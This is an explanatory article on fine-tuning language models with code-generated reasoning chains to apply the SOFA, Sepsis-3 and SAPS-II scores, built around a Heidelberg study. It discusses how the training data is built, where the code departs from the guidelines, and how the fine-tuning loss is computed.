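# Fine-tuning language models on written clinical reasoning to apply a fixed medical definition

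## Scoring rules in intensive care and how a language model is fine-tuned

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on an enormous general collection of text, some of it medical. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much narrower set of examples. For a medical definition, these can be thousands of worked cases, each showing every step from a real patient's measurements to the conclusion. Developers hope the model will write out the same kind of steps for new patients, so that doctors receive steps they can check along with each prediction.

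Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) fine-tuned language models on written clinical reasoning to apply a fixed definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They published this work, the Heidelberg study, as *Training and Evaluation of Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* in December 2025 and have since revised it. The study uses SOFA, a score for organ failure, and the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which includes that score. A nurse could work out either one by hand from a patient's chart.

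### The SOFA score

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score came out of a consensus meeting in 1994. Vincent, Moreno and colleagues (1996) published it in *The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure*. "Sepsis-related" became "Sequential" once doctors saw that the score was useful in other critical illnesses too. Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019) point out in *The SOFA score* that its designers wanted to describe how a patient's complications unfold, not to predict who would die. Higher scores are still associated with higher mortality.

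The score covers six organ systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, nervous system, and kidneys. Each receives between 0 points (normal) and 4 (worst), and the six subscores add up to a total between 0 and 24. A day's score uses the worst value of each measurement in those 24 hours, so a platelet count that dips to 45 in the night and recovers by noon still counts as 45. These are the thresholds for two of the organs:

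| Points | Clotting: platelets (thousands per microlitre) | Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dl) | Kidneys: urine output (ml per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 or more | below 1.2 | – |
| 1 | below 150 | 1.2–1.9 | – |
| 2 | below 100 | 2.0–3.4 | – |
| 3 | below 50 | 3.5–4.9 | below 500 |
| 4 | below 20 | above 5.0 | below 200 |

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The kidney subscore is the higher of two scores, one for creatinine and one for urine output. A patient with a healthy creatinine of 0.4 who passes only 150 ml of urine in a day therefore scores 4.

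The liver subscore works like the clotting one but uses the level of the pigment bilirubin instead of the platelet count. The nervous system subscore uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 15 in a fully alert patient down to 3. The circulation subscore is 1 when mean arterial pressure falls below 70 mmHg, and it rises further with the dose of drugs given to maintain blood pressure. The lung subscore uses the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A lung subscore of 3 or 4 also requires that the patient is on breathing support.

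Applying these rules is mostly mechanical, but anyone who turns them into code has to make some choices first. A creatinine of exactly 5.0 fits no row of the table. Under the convention that Lambden and colleagues give for such values, it would score zero points, the same as normal kidney function, which nobody can have intended. Sedation is a bigger problem because it lowers a patient's coma score independently of organ failure. Some research groups use an assumed score for sedated patients, while others carry forward the last score from before intubation.

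### Sepsis-3 as the Heidelberg study applies it

No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), written by a task force of 19 specialists, defines it as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Because no bedside measurement captures a dysregulated response, the task force also gave doctors practical criteria, which are suspected infection together with an acute rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. In a general hospital population with suspected infection, a SOFA score of 2 or more is associated with a risk of death of about 10%.

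The Heidelberg study turns this into a formula over two consecutive days:

SEPSIS = (SOFA for hours 25–48 − SOFA for hours 1–24 ≥ 2) AND suspected infection

Suspected infection means staff began antibiotics and took blood cultures within 24 hours of admission. The model's input includes this fact, so the model does not have to infer it.

One of the study's training examples describes a 75-year-old man with a suspected infection. On the first day, he scores 2 points for the nervous system, 1 for circulation and 2 for the lungs, a total of 5. On the second day, those subscores stay the same, but his urine output drops to 150 ml, which adds 4 points for the kidneys. His total rises by 4 to 9, so the formula classes him as septic.

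The Heidelberg formula compares each day's SOFA score with the previous day's, whereas Singer and colleagues tell doctors to assume a baseline of zero unless the patient is known to have had organ dysfunction before the infection. A previously healthy patient who arrives with an infection and a SOFA of 5 therefore meets their criteria on arrival, but counts as septic under the Heidelberg formula only if the score reaches 7 or more the next day. This makes the label closer to "worse by two points since yesterday, with an infection suspected" than to sepsis in general. That is a sensible thing to predict, but the results may not hold for other versions of the rule. Cohen and colleagues, whose labelling scheme the study follows, found in 2024 that subtle variations in how researchers implement Sepsis-3 markedly change the performance of prediction models.

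The formula also needs measurements from the second day, but only the first day's exist when the model makes its prediction. The model therefore has to write down its own estimates before it can score them. Staniek and colleagues call the scoring steps deductive, because the conclusion is certain once the measurement is, and the estimates inductive. A model can apply every threshold correctly and still be wrong about the patient if it estimates the second day's urine output badly.

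The revised version adds a second score, SAPS-II, which Le Gall, Lemeshow and Saulnier (1993) developed in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* using data from 13,152 patients in 12 countries. The score totals points for 17 variables, such as age, heart rate and urine output, and a logistic formula converts the total into a probability of death in hospital. For example, 37 points correspond to a probability of about 20%.

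### How a model learns to write the steps

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's input includes everything it has already written. When it reaches the words "the renal SOFA is", it has access to the urine output and creatinine it has just written, though it may not use them.

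The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model using pairs of texts, each consisting of an input and the exact output that should follow. In the Heidelberg study, the input is a patient's measurements in plain text, each with its time, followed by the question of whether the patient will be septic tomorrow. The output is the whole chain of steps and the verdict. At each token of that output, a penalty measures how little probability the model gave to the correct token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty.

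The fine-tuning text for Sepsis-3 presents the definition only through individual examples, such as a platelet count of 310 with a coagulation subscore of 0. The model has to learn the thresholds from thousands of these examples, because the text never states the definition as a general rule or includes a threshold table.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so Staniek and colleagues used low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2022. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA leaves each such matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, while A and B, at the study's width of 16, hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. BA can express only a limited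 family of changes to W, but this turned out to be ample for a fixed set of thresholds.

Prompting puts the rule into the model's input without changing its weights. In one-shot prompting, the input contains a single worked example. The study's prompt for Sepsis-3 consists of the SOFA table, a sentence with the two-point rule, and one complete worked patient, followed by the new patient's measurements. The prompted model has the definition itself, which the fine-tuned model lacks, but only one example of how to apply it.

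The SAPS-II prompt is inconsistent about age. Its list of age bands assigns 16 points to patients aged 70 to 74, but its worked example gives a 70-year-old woman only 15. This makes the one-shot results on SAPS-II slightly less reliable. The Sepsis-3 prompt does not have this problem because SOFA does not assign points for age.

### From scratchpads to medical models

Training on written steps began with arithmetic and computer programs. In 2021 Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results on what they called a scratchpad before giving the answer, for tasks such as long addition. This fine-tuning generalised well on problems in mathematics and logic that combine several operations, and the Heidelberg study takes its method from that work. A year later Wei and colleagues showed that a sufficiently large model would write such steps without further training if its prompt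 contained a few worked examples. This method, which they named chain-of-thought prompting, made written steps much easier to obtain because it needed only those examples instead of a training set.

Developers have mostly trained medical models on medical texts, sometimes including the guidelines themselves, and tested them with exam-style questions. These questions are a weak test of whether a model can work through a rule. Thapa and colleagues found in 2025 that factual recall is enough to answer the vast majority of questions in the usual medical benchmarks. In 2024, Hager and colleagues reported that language models fail to follow clinical guidelines when making decisions about patients.

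From 2024, several groups turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model by Chen and colleagues, is an early example. In the basic form of the method, the reward depends on the final answer, so the model can write anything before the answer that helps earn the reward. The resulting reasoning can be long and fluent but wrong at some steps. Fan and colleagues verified individual steps in radiology, but Staniek and colleagues found little other work of this kind when they surveyed the field.

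A consensus definition makes this kind of checking easy to automate, because each scoring step has one right answer that a short program can compute from the hospital record. The same program can therefore generate the training text and later grade the model's output without a doctor.

### The Heidelberg study and its two questions

Michael Staniek, Artem Sokolov and Stefan Riezler work in computational linguistics at Heidelberg University. Sokolov, who was an adviser on the work, is also at Google DeepMind. They argue that research on early prediction in medicine has focused on accuracy and neglected explanations that a practitioner could trust. They want a model that follows a guideline step by step and shows the steps. They are wary of calling what the model does "reasoning", and in the first version of their paper they write "inference process" instead.

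Staniek and colleagues took their patients from MIMIC-III, a free database of deidentified records that, according to MIT, covers more than forty thousand people treated in the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. They kept adults with at least 24 hours in intensive care, which left 44,858 stays. They split these so that no patient appears in both the training and the test data, and drew 15,000 two-day windows for fine-tuning and 3,000 for testing. Only 7.3% of the test windows are positive for sepsis. Each record includes up to 131 clinical variables, and SOFA uses 15 of them.

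The fine-tuned model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, followed the rules far more reliably than the same model with only one-shot prompting, a Llama with 70 billion weights, Me-LLaMA (a model trained on medical texts), and a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All of these models are old and most are small by the standards of late 2026, so the comparison is better evidence of how much fine-tuning improves a small model than of how well a leading model can do with prompting.

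Anyone with the definition can check from the text whether such a model applies the rule correctly. If the model writes that urine output will be 150 ml, the kidney subscore has to be 4, and if the total rises by 4 with an infection suspected, the verdict has to be sepsis. This is easily confused with a second question, whether the text shows how the model reached its answer, which reading the text alone can't settle. A network could arrive at "will develop sepsis" from some pattern in the raw measurements and still write a flawless chain of reasoning that ends in the same words, because it learned to write flawless chains.

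Staniek and colleagues count how many of the written conclusions follow from the written premises. They call this derivation correctness and say it also measures faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The count shows that the reasoning and the answer agree. Testing whether the answer came from the reasoning requires a different method, such as changing one step and checking whether the answer changes.

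## Writing the gold-standard reasoning text

In the Heidelberg study, a program writes the thousands of worked examples needed for training. It reads a patient's record, applies the definition and puts the results into English sentences. The output, called the gold-standard chain, is both the text the model learns to write and the answer key for grading the model's own chains later. A mistake in the program therefore affects both training and grading, so a model that has learned the mistake is marked correct when it repeats it.

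### Which definitions a program can write out

The method requires a definition that always gives the same result for the same inputs, and a hospital record that stores those inputs as numbers. Staniek and colleagues chose SOFA, Sepsis-3 and SAPS-II because all three meet these conditions, and they caution that their results do not extend to guidelines in general. The international criteria for acute kidney injury would probably work too, since they use creatinine and urine output.

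Psychiatric diagnosis is much harder to fit into this scheme because it depends on interviews. Multiple sclerosis poses a similar problem because its criteria depend partly on magnetic resonance images. A program could still apply the last step of such a definition, such as checking whether a patient has enough symptoms, but a person would first have to decide whether each symptom is present. A model trained on the resulting text would learn to count symptoms but not to decide whether each one is present, which is the difficult part of the diagnosis.

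A small part of Sepsis-3 also depends on judgement, namely whether a doctor suspects an infection. The record contains only indirect evidence of that suspicion, so the code looks for antibiotics and blood cultures.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 studies, sorts training data by how it can be checked. Programs can check mathematics and computer code, whereas medical data usually need a judge. The Heidelberg study moves one medical task into the group that programs can check. Li and colleagues add that "correct" always means correct according to a particular version of the checker. The Heidelberg chains are correct according to the study's own code, so they are correct under Sepsis-3 only as far as that code matches the guideline.

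### From hospital records to 15,000 examples

The 44,858 intensive care stays contain 56 million data points. Staniek and colleagues assigned 28,708 stays to fine-tuning, 7,270 to development (used for choosing settings) and 8,880 to testing. They split the data by patient because two days from the same person's stay look alike, and a model could otherwise score well on a test case because it had been trained on the same patient. To save computing time, they limited training to 15,000 windows, about one for every two stays in the fine-tuning group.

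For each day in a window, the code reduces a variable's readings to the one number the score uses, such as the lowest platelet count, the highest creatinine, or the sum of all urine entries. If a day has no reading, the code carries forward the value from the day before, but nothing older. It then applies the thresholds and adds up the points.

A template of fixed sentences with blanks turns the results into prose. Every Sepsis-3 example therefore describes the platelet count and its subscore in the same words, and only the numbers change. Staniek and colleagues wrote the Sepsis-3 template by hand and had Claude, a language model from Anthropic, write the template code for SAPS-II. Fixed wording makes marking easy because a second program can find each number by the words around it. But the model is trained on only one wording of each step, and the researchers have not tested how it performs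 on reworded text.

### The 75-year-old's chain, line by line

The input for the 75-year-old man from the previous section is a long list of readings with their times. An entry such as "DBP at time -22.37: 49.0" records a diastolic blood pressure of 49 taken 22.37 hours before the moment of prediction. After the question about sepsis, the gold-standard chain goes through the six organs for the first day and then again for the second:

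| Organ | First day | Points | Second day | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | eye 4 + motor 6 + verbal 1 = 11 | 2 | same | 2 |
| Circulation | lowest mean arterial pressure 55.333, no drugs | 1 | 65.333, no drugs | 1 |
| Lungs | oxygen pressure 100 ÷ oxygen fraction 0.5 = 200 | 2 | same | 2 |
| Clotting | platelets 310 | 0 | same | 0 |
| Liver | bilirubin 1 | 0 | same | 0 |
| Kidneys | urine 1,095 ml, creatinine 0.4 | 0 | urine 150 ml, creatinine 0.4 | 4 |
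| **Total** | | **5** | | **9** |

The patient's lung ratio of 200 is exactly on a threshold. It earns 2 points, whereas a ratio below 200 can earn 3. The second day's numbers are the actual values from his record, but the template puts them in the future tense because a model in use will have to forecast them.

After the two totals, the chain names the failing organ, the kidneys, and closes with the verdict that he will develop sepsis.

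### The SAPS-II chain

SAPS-II describes a single day, so its chain needs no forecast. The published example is a 70-year-old woman. Her age adds 15 points, a systolic blood pressure of 93 adds 5, a lung ratio of 770 adds 6 and a urine output of 140 ml adds 11. Nine other measurements, from heart rate to bilirubin, add nothing. The total is 37, which the chain converts into a probability of death in hospital:

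logit = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × 37 + 0.9971 × ln(37 + 1) = −1.409

probability = e^(−1.409) / (1 + e^(−1.409)) = 0.196

The second term of the logit is 2.727 and the third is 3.627, which gives a logit of −1.409. Since e^(−1.409) is about 0.244, the probability is 0.244 / 1.244, or 19.6%. The chain leaves out the intermediate products, but it includes the logit formula with her score filled in, so a reader can repeat this step with a calculator.

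The 15 points for age match the original score, so the mistake is in the one-shot prompt's age list, which also has no entry for 75 to 79. A prompted model that follows that list would therefore lose marks against this answer key.

### Working that the text leaves out

The text specifies some parts of how to reach the score better than others. It is thorough about thresholds. Each organ's measurements come before its subscore, so the relevant numbers are already in the model's context when it writes the subscore.

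The training text leaves out the steps from the raw readings to those measurements. The record contains no mean arterial pressure that the code could use directly, so Staniek and colleagues calculated it from the systolic and diastolic pressures. The usual formula adds one third of the systolic pressure to two thirds of the diastolic. The man's first pair of readings, 105 and 49, gives 67.7. To write "55.333", the model has to do this for every pair in the list and pick the lowest result, but the text shows neither step. It also gives the urine total of 1,095 ml without the entries that make it up, and the SOFA total of 5 without the addition. If the model writes a wrong minimum, a reader can't tell from the chain where it went wrong.

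The ending has a different weakness. Its last sentence states that the patient will develop sepsis before giving the reason, "because total SOFA increased by 4". A language model writes from left to right, so a reason written after the verdict can't have helped to produce it. The totals 5 and 9 are already in the text and are easy to subtract, but the model has to do the subtraction inside the network, where nobody can check it, before it writes the verdict.

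In the septic example, the sentence about the kidneys mentions the rise of 4 before the verdict, but the published examples of patients who do not develop sepsis have no such sentence and go straight from the second total to the verdict. After that total, the septic chain continues with "This calculation means" and the others with "The patient will not". A model that has learned this pattern has in effect chosen its answer by the first word after the second total, before it has written any difference between the totals.

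A better template would write out the subtraction, compare the result with 2, restate whether doctors suspect an infection, and only then give the verdict. This would add perhaps twenty words to each chain. The model could then use the subtraction to reach its verdict, though the new template would not prove that it does.

Reasoning text generated by a program still needs to be checked for errors. In one example from the first version of the study, the first-day SOFA total is 5 and the second-day subscores add up to 9, but the stated conclusion is that the score "increased by 0". The revised version replaces this with an example in which both totals are 15. The error may have been only in the printed figure, but a short script that recalculates every total and difference would find any similar errors in the training data.

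### Where the code departs from the guideline

The lung subscore is the clearest example of how a small shortcut can change a label. Under the SOFA rules, a patient needs breathing support to score 3 or 4. Staniek and colleagues had no data on ventilation type, and their code appears to ignore this condition. In the worked example for their Sepsis-3 prompt, a ratio of 141 scores 3 points with no mention of breathing support. Suppose the ratio falls from 210 to 90 in a patient with an infection but no ventilator. The subscore should stay at 2, but if the condition is ignored it rises to 4, and that increase alone is enough to label the patient septic.

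The ratio is also slightly off. The code divides the day's lowest oxygen pressure by the day's lowest oxygen fraction, even if staff recorded them hours apart. For example, if a patient has a pressure of 100 on pure oxygen in the morning and 120 on 50% oxygen in the evening, the true ratios are 100 and 240. The code instead computes 100 / 0.5 = 200 and misses the morning's much lower ratio. This error can only make the lungs look healthier than they were at their worst, because dividing by the day's lowest fraction gives the highest ratio for a given pressure.

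For the coma score, combining separate minima has the opposite effect. The code adds the day's lowest eye, motor and verbal scores, and the sum can be lower than any total the patient had. The 75-year-old has full marks for eyes and movement but the minimum for speech, which is typical of someone who is awake but has a breathing tube, so his 2 points may come from the tube. He has them on both days, so they don't affect the difference.

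Missing measurements cause more trouble. When an organ has no usable value, the code gives it a subscore of 0. This convention is common, and *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria* (Shah, MacCallum and colleagues, 2021) used it in a study of British intensive care units, but it can create a false rise. If nobody measures bilirubin until the second day, when it is 3.0, the liver subscore rises from 0 to 2, although the patient's bilirubin may have been the same all along.

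The chains also appear to present filled-in values as measurements. Most readings in the examples have a decimal place, such as 310.0 or 0.4, but bilirubin is written as 1 for both the man and the woman, which is probably a default. A doctor who reads "The maximum Bilirubin (Total) is 1" cannot tell whether a laboratory ran the test.

The woman's lung ratio of 770 is almost certainly a default too. Healthy people usually have a ratio between 350 and 450. Another of the study's examples lists an oxygen pressure of 770 mmHg, which is higher than total atmospheric pressure at sea level. The value seems meant to indicate no lung problem, and in SOFA it does earn 0 points. But SAPS-II scores the ratio only for patients on breathing support, and gives them at least 6 points. The default therefore gives this woman 6 points, even though she has a full coma score, including for speech, and so probably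 had no breathing tube.

Her urine output is doubtful as well. The record shows 80 ml and 60 ml in the first two hours, which make up the whole day's total of 140 ml. Either her kidneys had almost stopped working or staff had stopped writing the amounts down, and the total would be the same in both cases. Removing the 6 points for the lungs lowers her predicted risk of death from 20% to 12%, and removing the 11 points for urine as well lowers it to 4%.

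SAPS-II also counts the type of admission and three serious chronic diseases, but the reasoning chain leaves out both. In the original score, a medical admission adds 6 points more than planned surgery. Adding those points to her printed total of 37 would raise her predicted risk of death to 31%. A fine-tuned model can therefore reproduce the chain perfectly and still give the wrong SAPS-II score.

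### How the label decides who is septic

Some differences between the code and the guideline are choices any researcher would have to make, because Sepsis-3 leaves them open. For instance, the guideline does not fix when sepsis begins. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) compared three readings on MIMIC-III, which the Heidelberg study also uses. Sepsis can begin when the organs deteriorate, when doctors first suspect an infection, or at whichever of the two comes first. Depending on the reading, between 867 and 2,178 admissions counted as septic. The Heidelberg study uses organ deterioration, which Cohen and colleagues consider the most clinically meaningful.

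The researchers then trained three kinds of prediction model on each interpretation of the definition and measured how well each model ranked septic patients above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the definition moved the score by up to 0.06, and changing the model moved it by 0.01 to 0.05. The weakest model on the easiest definition scored 0.844, while the strongest model on the hardest definition scored 0.829. Much of the gap between definitions came from differences in which patients they excluded, and it shrank when the researchers applied the same exclusions throughout. The warning therefore applies to the choice of patients as well as the formula.

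Cohen and colleagues dropped all records from the hospital's older computer system because staff had rarely entered antibiotics there before 2004. They also left out heart and chest surgery patients, whose routine organ support can look like organ failure. Staniek and colleagues describe filtering only by age, recorded sex and length of stay. If their data still include the older records, some infected patients count as uninfected because nobody entered their antibiotics, and the model learns to label them as not septic.

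The largest effects come from how researchers measure the rise in SOFA. Verboom, Frencken and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients*, applied several versions of the rule to the same patients with suspected infections in two Dutch intensive care units:

| Rule for organ failure | Septic, infection at admission (1,081 patients) | Septic, infection acquired in the unit (501 patients) |
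|---|---|---|
| SOFA rises by 2 within four days | 90% | 52% |
| SOFA rises by 2 within two days | 68% | 22% |
| SOFA is 2 or more within four days | 96% | 99% |

The Heidelberg formula is closest to the rule in the second row, which is the strictest. It misses slow decline, because a patient who gets worse by one point a day never meets it. Among patients who arrived with an infection, the strictest rule did not pick out sicker people. Under all three rules, 27% to 28% of the septic patients died in hospital, so mortality gives little reason to prefer one rule for this group.

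The experts behind Sepsis-3 have not settled the matter either. *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis* (Centner, Schoettler and colleagues, 2020) reports that the main analyses validating Sepsis-3 used a SOFA score of 2 or more, and that the criterion of a 2-point rise came from a later analysis of the same data. The definition's corresponding author later stated that a score of 2 was enough, with no need to calculate a change. By that standard, the 75-year-old already had sepsis on the first day, when he scored 5, and the question in his training example is asked a day late.

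In *The Impact of Common Variations in SOFA Score Calculations on Sepsis Surveillance*, Alrawashdeh, Klompas and Rhee (2023) studied more than a million hospital admissions in Massachusetts. They found similar numbers of sepsis cases whether they filled gaps with normal values, averages or the last known value. This makes it less likely that the zeros in the Heidelberg code distort the overall number of cases, although they can still mislabel individual patients. The choice of lung measurement mattered much more, because using a fingertip oxygen sensor reading when no blood gas was available raised the measured incidence of sepsis from 14.2% to 19.7%. SOFA-2, a recent update of the score, allows this substitute (*Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*).

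The label also affects how good a finished model appears. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a commercial sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis-3 labelled 2.9% of the visits septic, compared with 1.2% for a definition based on the US Medicare quality rules and 2.0% for one that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance. The same model, tested on the same visits, scored 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85 respectively on the same ranking scale.

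### What a builder has to decide

Anyone writing such training text for a new definition faces the same choices, of which the baseline affects the labels most. Assuming a SOFA of zero before admission follows the published advice of Singer and colleagues and catches people who arrive already ill, but in intensive care it makes nearly every infected patient septic, which leaves little to predict. Comparing each day with the one before suits an early-warning tool better but misses slow decline. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) explain in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* that a broader label gives a model more septic patients to learn from, but those patients are less severely ill and harder to tell apart from patients without sepsis.

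A builder could also raise the share of chains that end in sepsis. If septic windows are as rare in the Heidelberg training data as in the test data, only about 1,100 of the 15,000 chains end that way. A higher share would give the model more practice with septic cases, but it might then predict sepsis too often on an ordinary ward.

Replacing missing values with a default number keeps every sentence in the same form. Writing "not measured" instead requires a second version of each sentence and a marking program that recognises both. The extra work seems worthwhile, because otherwise the model learns to report normal results for tests that nobody ran.

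How much working to show depends on the step. Adding the time of the lowest platelet count takes a few tokens and lets a reader find the reading in the record. Listing every urine entry could double the length of the reasoning, and the model can make a mistake with each additional number. A running total every six hours would be a reasonable compromise.

The choice between one fixed wording and several is less clear. A single wording makes marking reliable, which is necessary for studying step-by-step correctness. Varied wording might make the model less dependent on exact phrases. A language model could produce the variants with little effort, but each would need checking against the code. Li and colleagues also warn that a model trained on another model's text can pick up its style and habits along with its answers.

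Finally, someone has to test the code against real charts. Dutta and colleagues checked their definitions by reviewing 35 randomly chosen patient records by hand. An intensive care doctor could do the same for a Heidelberg-style data set in a day or two, and would probably notice implausible values such as an oxygen pressure of 770. Li and colleagues recommend publishing the checker's version and known faults with the data.

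## Training on every token of the chain

Once the 15,000 chains exist, training consists of making each of them more probable as the model's output. Training reduces the token-level loss, a penalty summed over the whole target text:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the input, which for the 75-year-old man is his list of readings and the question about sepsis, and y_t is the token at position t of his gold-standard chain. The vertical bar means "given", so p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token when it has the input and all the earlier correct tokens. The sign Σ adds up the results for every position. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the penalty zero or positive. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the penalty, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01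 adds 4.6.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so e^(−L) is the probability that the model would write the entire chain exactly as the code wrote it. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss as a sum like this one. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) divides the sum by the number of tokens. For chains of nearly equal length, like the Heidelberg ones, this mostly just rescales the loss.

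### One training step

The man's chain for the second day gives a urine output of 150 ml and a creatinine of 0.4, and continues "the renal SOFA will be 4". The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token:

| Token | Probability early in training | Penalty | Probability late in training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
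| renal | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SOFA | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| will | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| be | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | **3.30** | | **0.06** |

Suppose that early in training the model gives "4" a probability of 0.20, "0" a probability of 0.55 and "3" a probability of 0.10. The network computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. To reduce the penalty, training pushes the raw score of "4" up with a strength of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. It pushes the scores of "0" and "3" down with strengths of 0.55 and 0.10. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how each adjustable weight affected those scores. The software then combines the results for all tokens in the chain and changes all the weights slightly at once.

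The penalty depends only on the probability of the correct token, so near misses get no credit. Probability assigned to an incorrect "3" is penalized as much as probability assigned to an incorrect "0". When the record gives a urine total of 1,095 ml, 1,090 ml therefore counts as just as wrong as 40 ml, although the study's marking later accepts values within 5%.

Some penalties, such as the one on the 150 ml, can't reach zero. That value was measured on the second day, and the first day's readings don't determine it. If urine output falls below 200 ml in three out of ten patients with records like his, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving values below 200 ml a total probability of 0.3. The penalty on the kidney subscore can fall to zero, because the 150 is already in the text by then.

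### Correct text in training, the model's own text in use

During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if its earlier guesses were wrong. If it gives most of its probability to a kidney subscore of 0 when the correct subscore is 4, it incurs the penalty, but it still predicts the next token from text containing the 4. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training fast because the software has the whole target text in advance and can process all positions together.

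A doctor using the finished model has no correct chain to supply, so the model continues from its own text. Suppose the model forecasts a urine output of 400 ml for the 75-year-old instead of 150. The kidney subscore becomes 3, the total 8 and the rise 3, and the verdict is still sepsis. If it forecasts 600 ml, the subscore is 0, the total stays at 5 and the verdict changes to no sepsis. In both cases, the model applies the rule correctly at every step after the urine output. Staniek and colleagues point out that early errors necessarily carry through the rest of the chain.

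After a wrong forecast, the model is still continuing from familiar text, because many patients in the training data did pass 600 ml. A wrong subscore leaves it with text unlike any training example, because the code never writes a urine output of 150 ml followed by a kidney subscore of 0. The model might then add up the subscores it has written and get 5, or give the total that fits the measurements, which is 9. The chains also contain no corrections, so the model has no examples of fixing a mistake. Reinforcement learning reduces the mismatch between the training chains and the model's own chains by training on the model's attempts.

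### How much of the chain carries a decision

The published Sepsis-3 chain for the 75-year-old has 387 words and numbers. The following count is illustrative, because a real tokenizer splits items such as "Norepinephrine" and "55.333" into several tokens:

| Part of the chain | Words and numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template wording | 333 | 86% |
| Measurements and values calculated from them | 34 | 9% |
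| Organ subscores | 12 | 3% |
| SOFA totals and the rise between them | 4 | 1% |
| Words that depend on the outcome ("This", "kidney", "develop", "suspected") | 4 | 1% |

Only 20 of the 387 items, about 5%, state a subscore, a total, a rise or part of the conclusion. These and the measurements make up the 54 items that can differ from one patient to the next. If each of the 54 had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 42% of chains would contain at least one error.

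A researcher can also separate the two kinds of token automatically. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning (2024)* describes a method that pairs each input with an output from a different example and fine-tunes a model on the mismatched pairs. Tokens that become easier to predict count as boilerplate, since they don't depend on the input. If the man's readings were paired with another patient's chain, the model could still learn to predict "the renal SOFA will be", but not the 4 that follows. The method would probably also class many of the chain's zeros for blood pressure drugs as boilerplate, because most patients receive none of a given drug. For the few who do receive it, that number can decide the circulation subscore.

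Although every token has equal weight in the loss, template wording matters less as training proceeds because the model learns fixed sentences quickly. A token with a probability of 0.999 hardly changes the model's parameters. Once the template words reach that probability, all 333 together add about 0.33 to the loss, while a single forecast with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Late in training, most of the remaining loss therefore probably comes from the second day's measurements.

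### Giving some tokens more weight

Equal weighting is the usual choice because, as *VCORE (2025)* explains, it gives an unbiased estimate of the direction that would reduce the loss on the full population of examples. But the paper also argues that a model learns more from some tokens than from others, and that chains written by a language model often contain invented or irrelevant steps. Chains generated by code have less of this random noise.

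*Balanced Thinking (2026)*, a paper on models that process both images and text, argues that the loss on a long chain can outweigh the penalty for a wrong final answer. In the Heidelberg chain, a model that gave "develop" a probability of only 0.1 would incur an extra penalty of 2.3 at that word, but this would raise the loss averaged over 387 items by just 0.006. The paper proposes giving the reasoning and the answer separate weights and changing them gradually during training.

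Shi and colleagues tested several versions of the loss on five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, using mathematics problems and other reasoning tasks. In the answer-only version, the model still received the reasoning as context, but the loss was computed only on the answer. This gave more accurate answers than training on every token for four of the five models, but the output often lost its required structure. For the 8-billion-weight model, the share of correctly structured outputs on school mathematics problems fell from 99.8% to 59.1%.

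The paper's own method trains first on every token and then only on the answer. On a score weighted 70% on accuracy and 30% on structure, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.84 with this method, compared with 0.72 for answer-only training and 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that gain came from adding markers around the reasoning and the answer, which alone raised the score to 0.80. The smallest model's results are hard to interpret because its printed scores on two benchmarks are identical to four decimal places under three of the four methods, which looks like a copying error.

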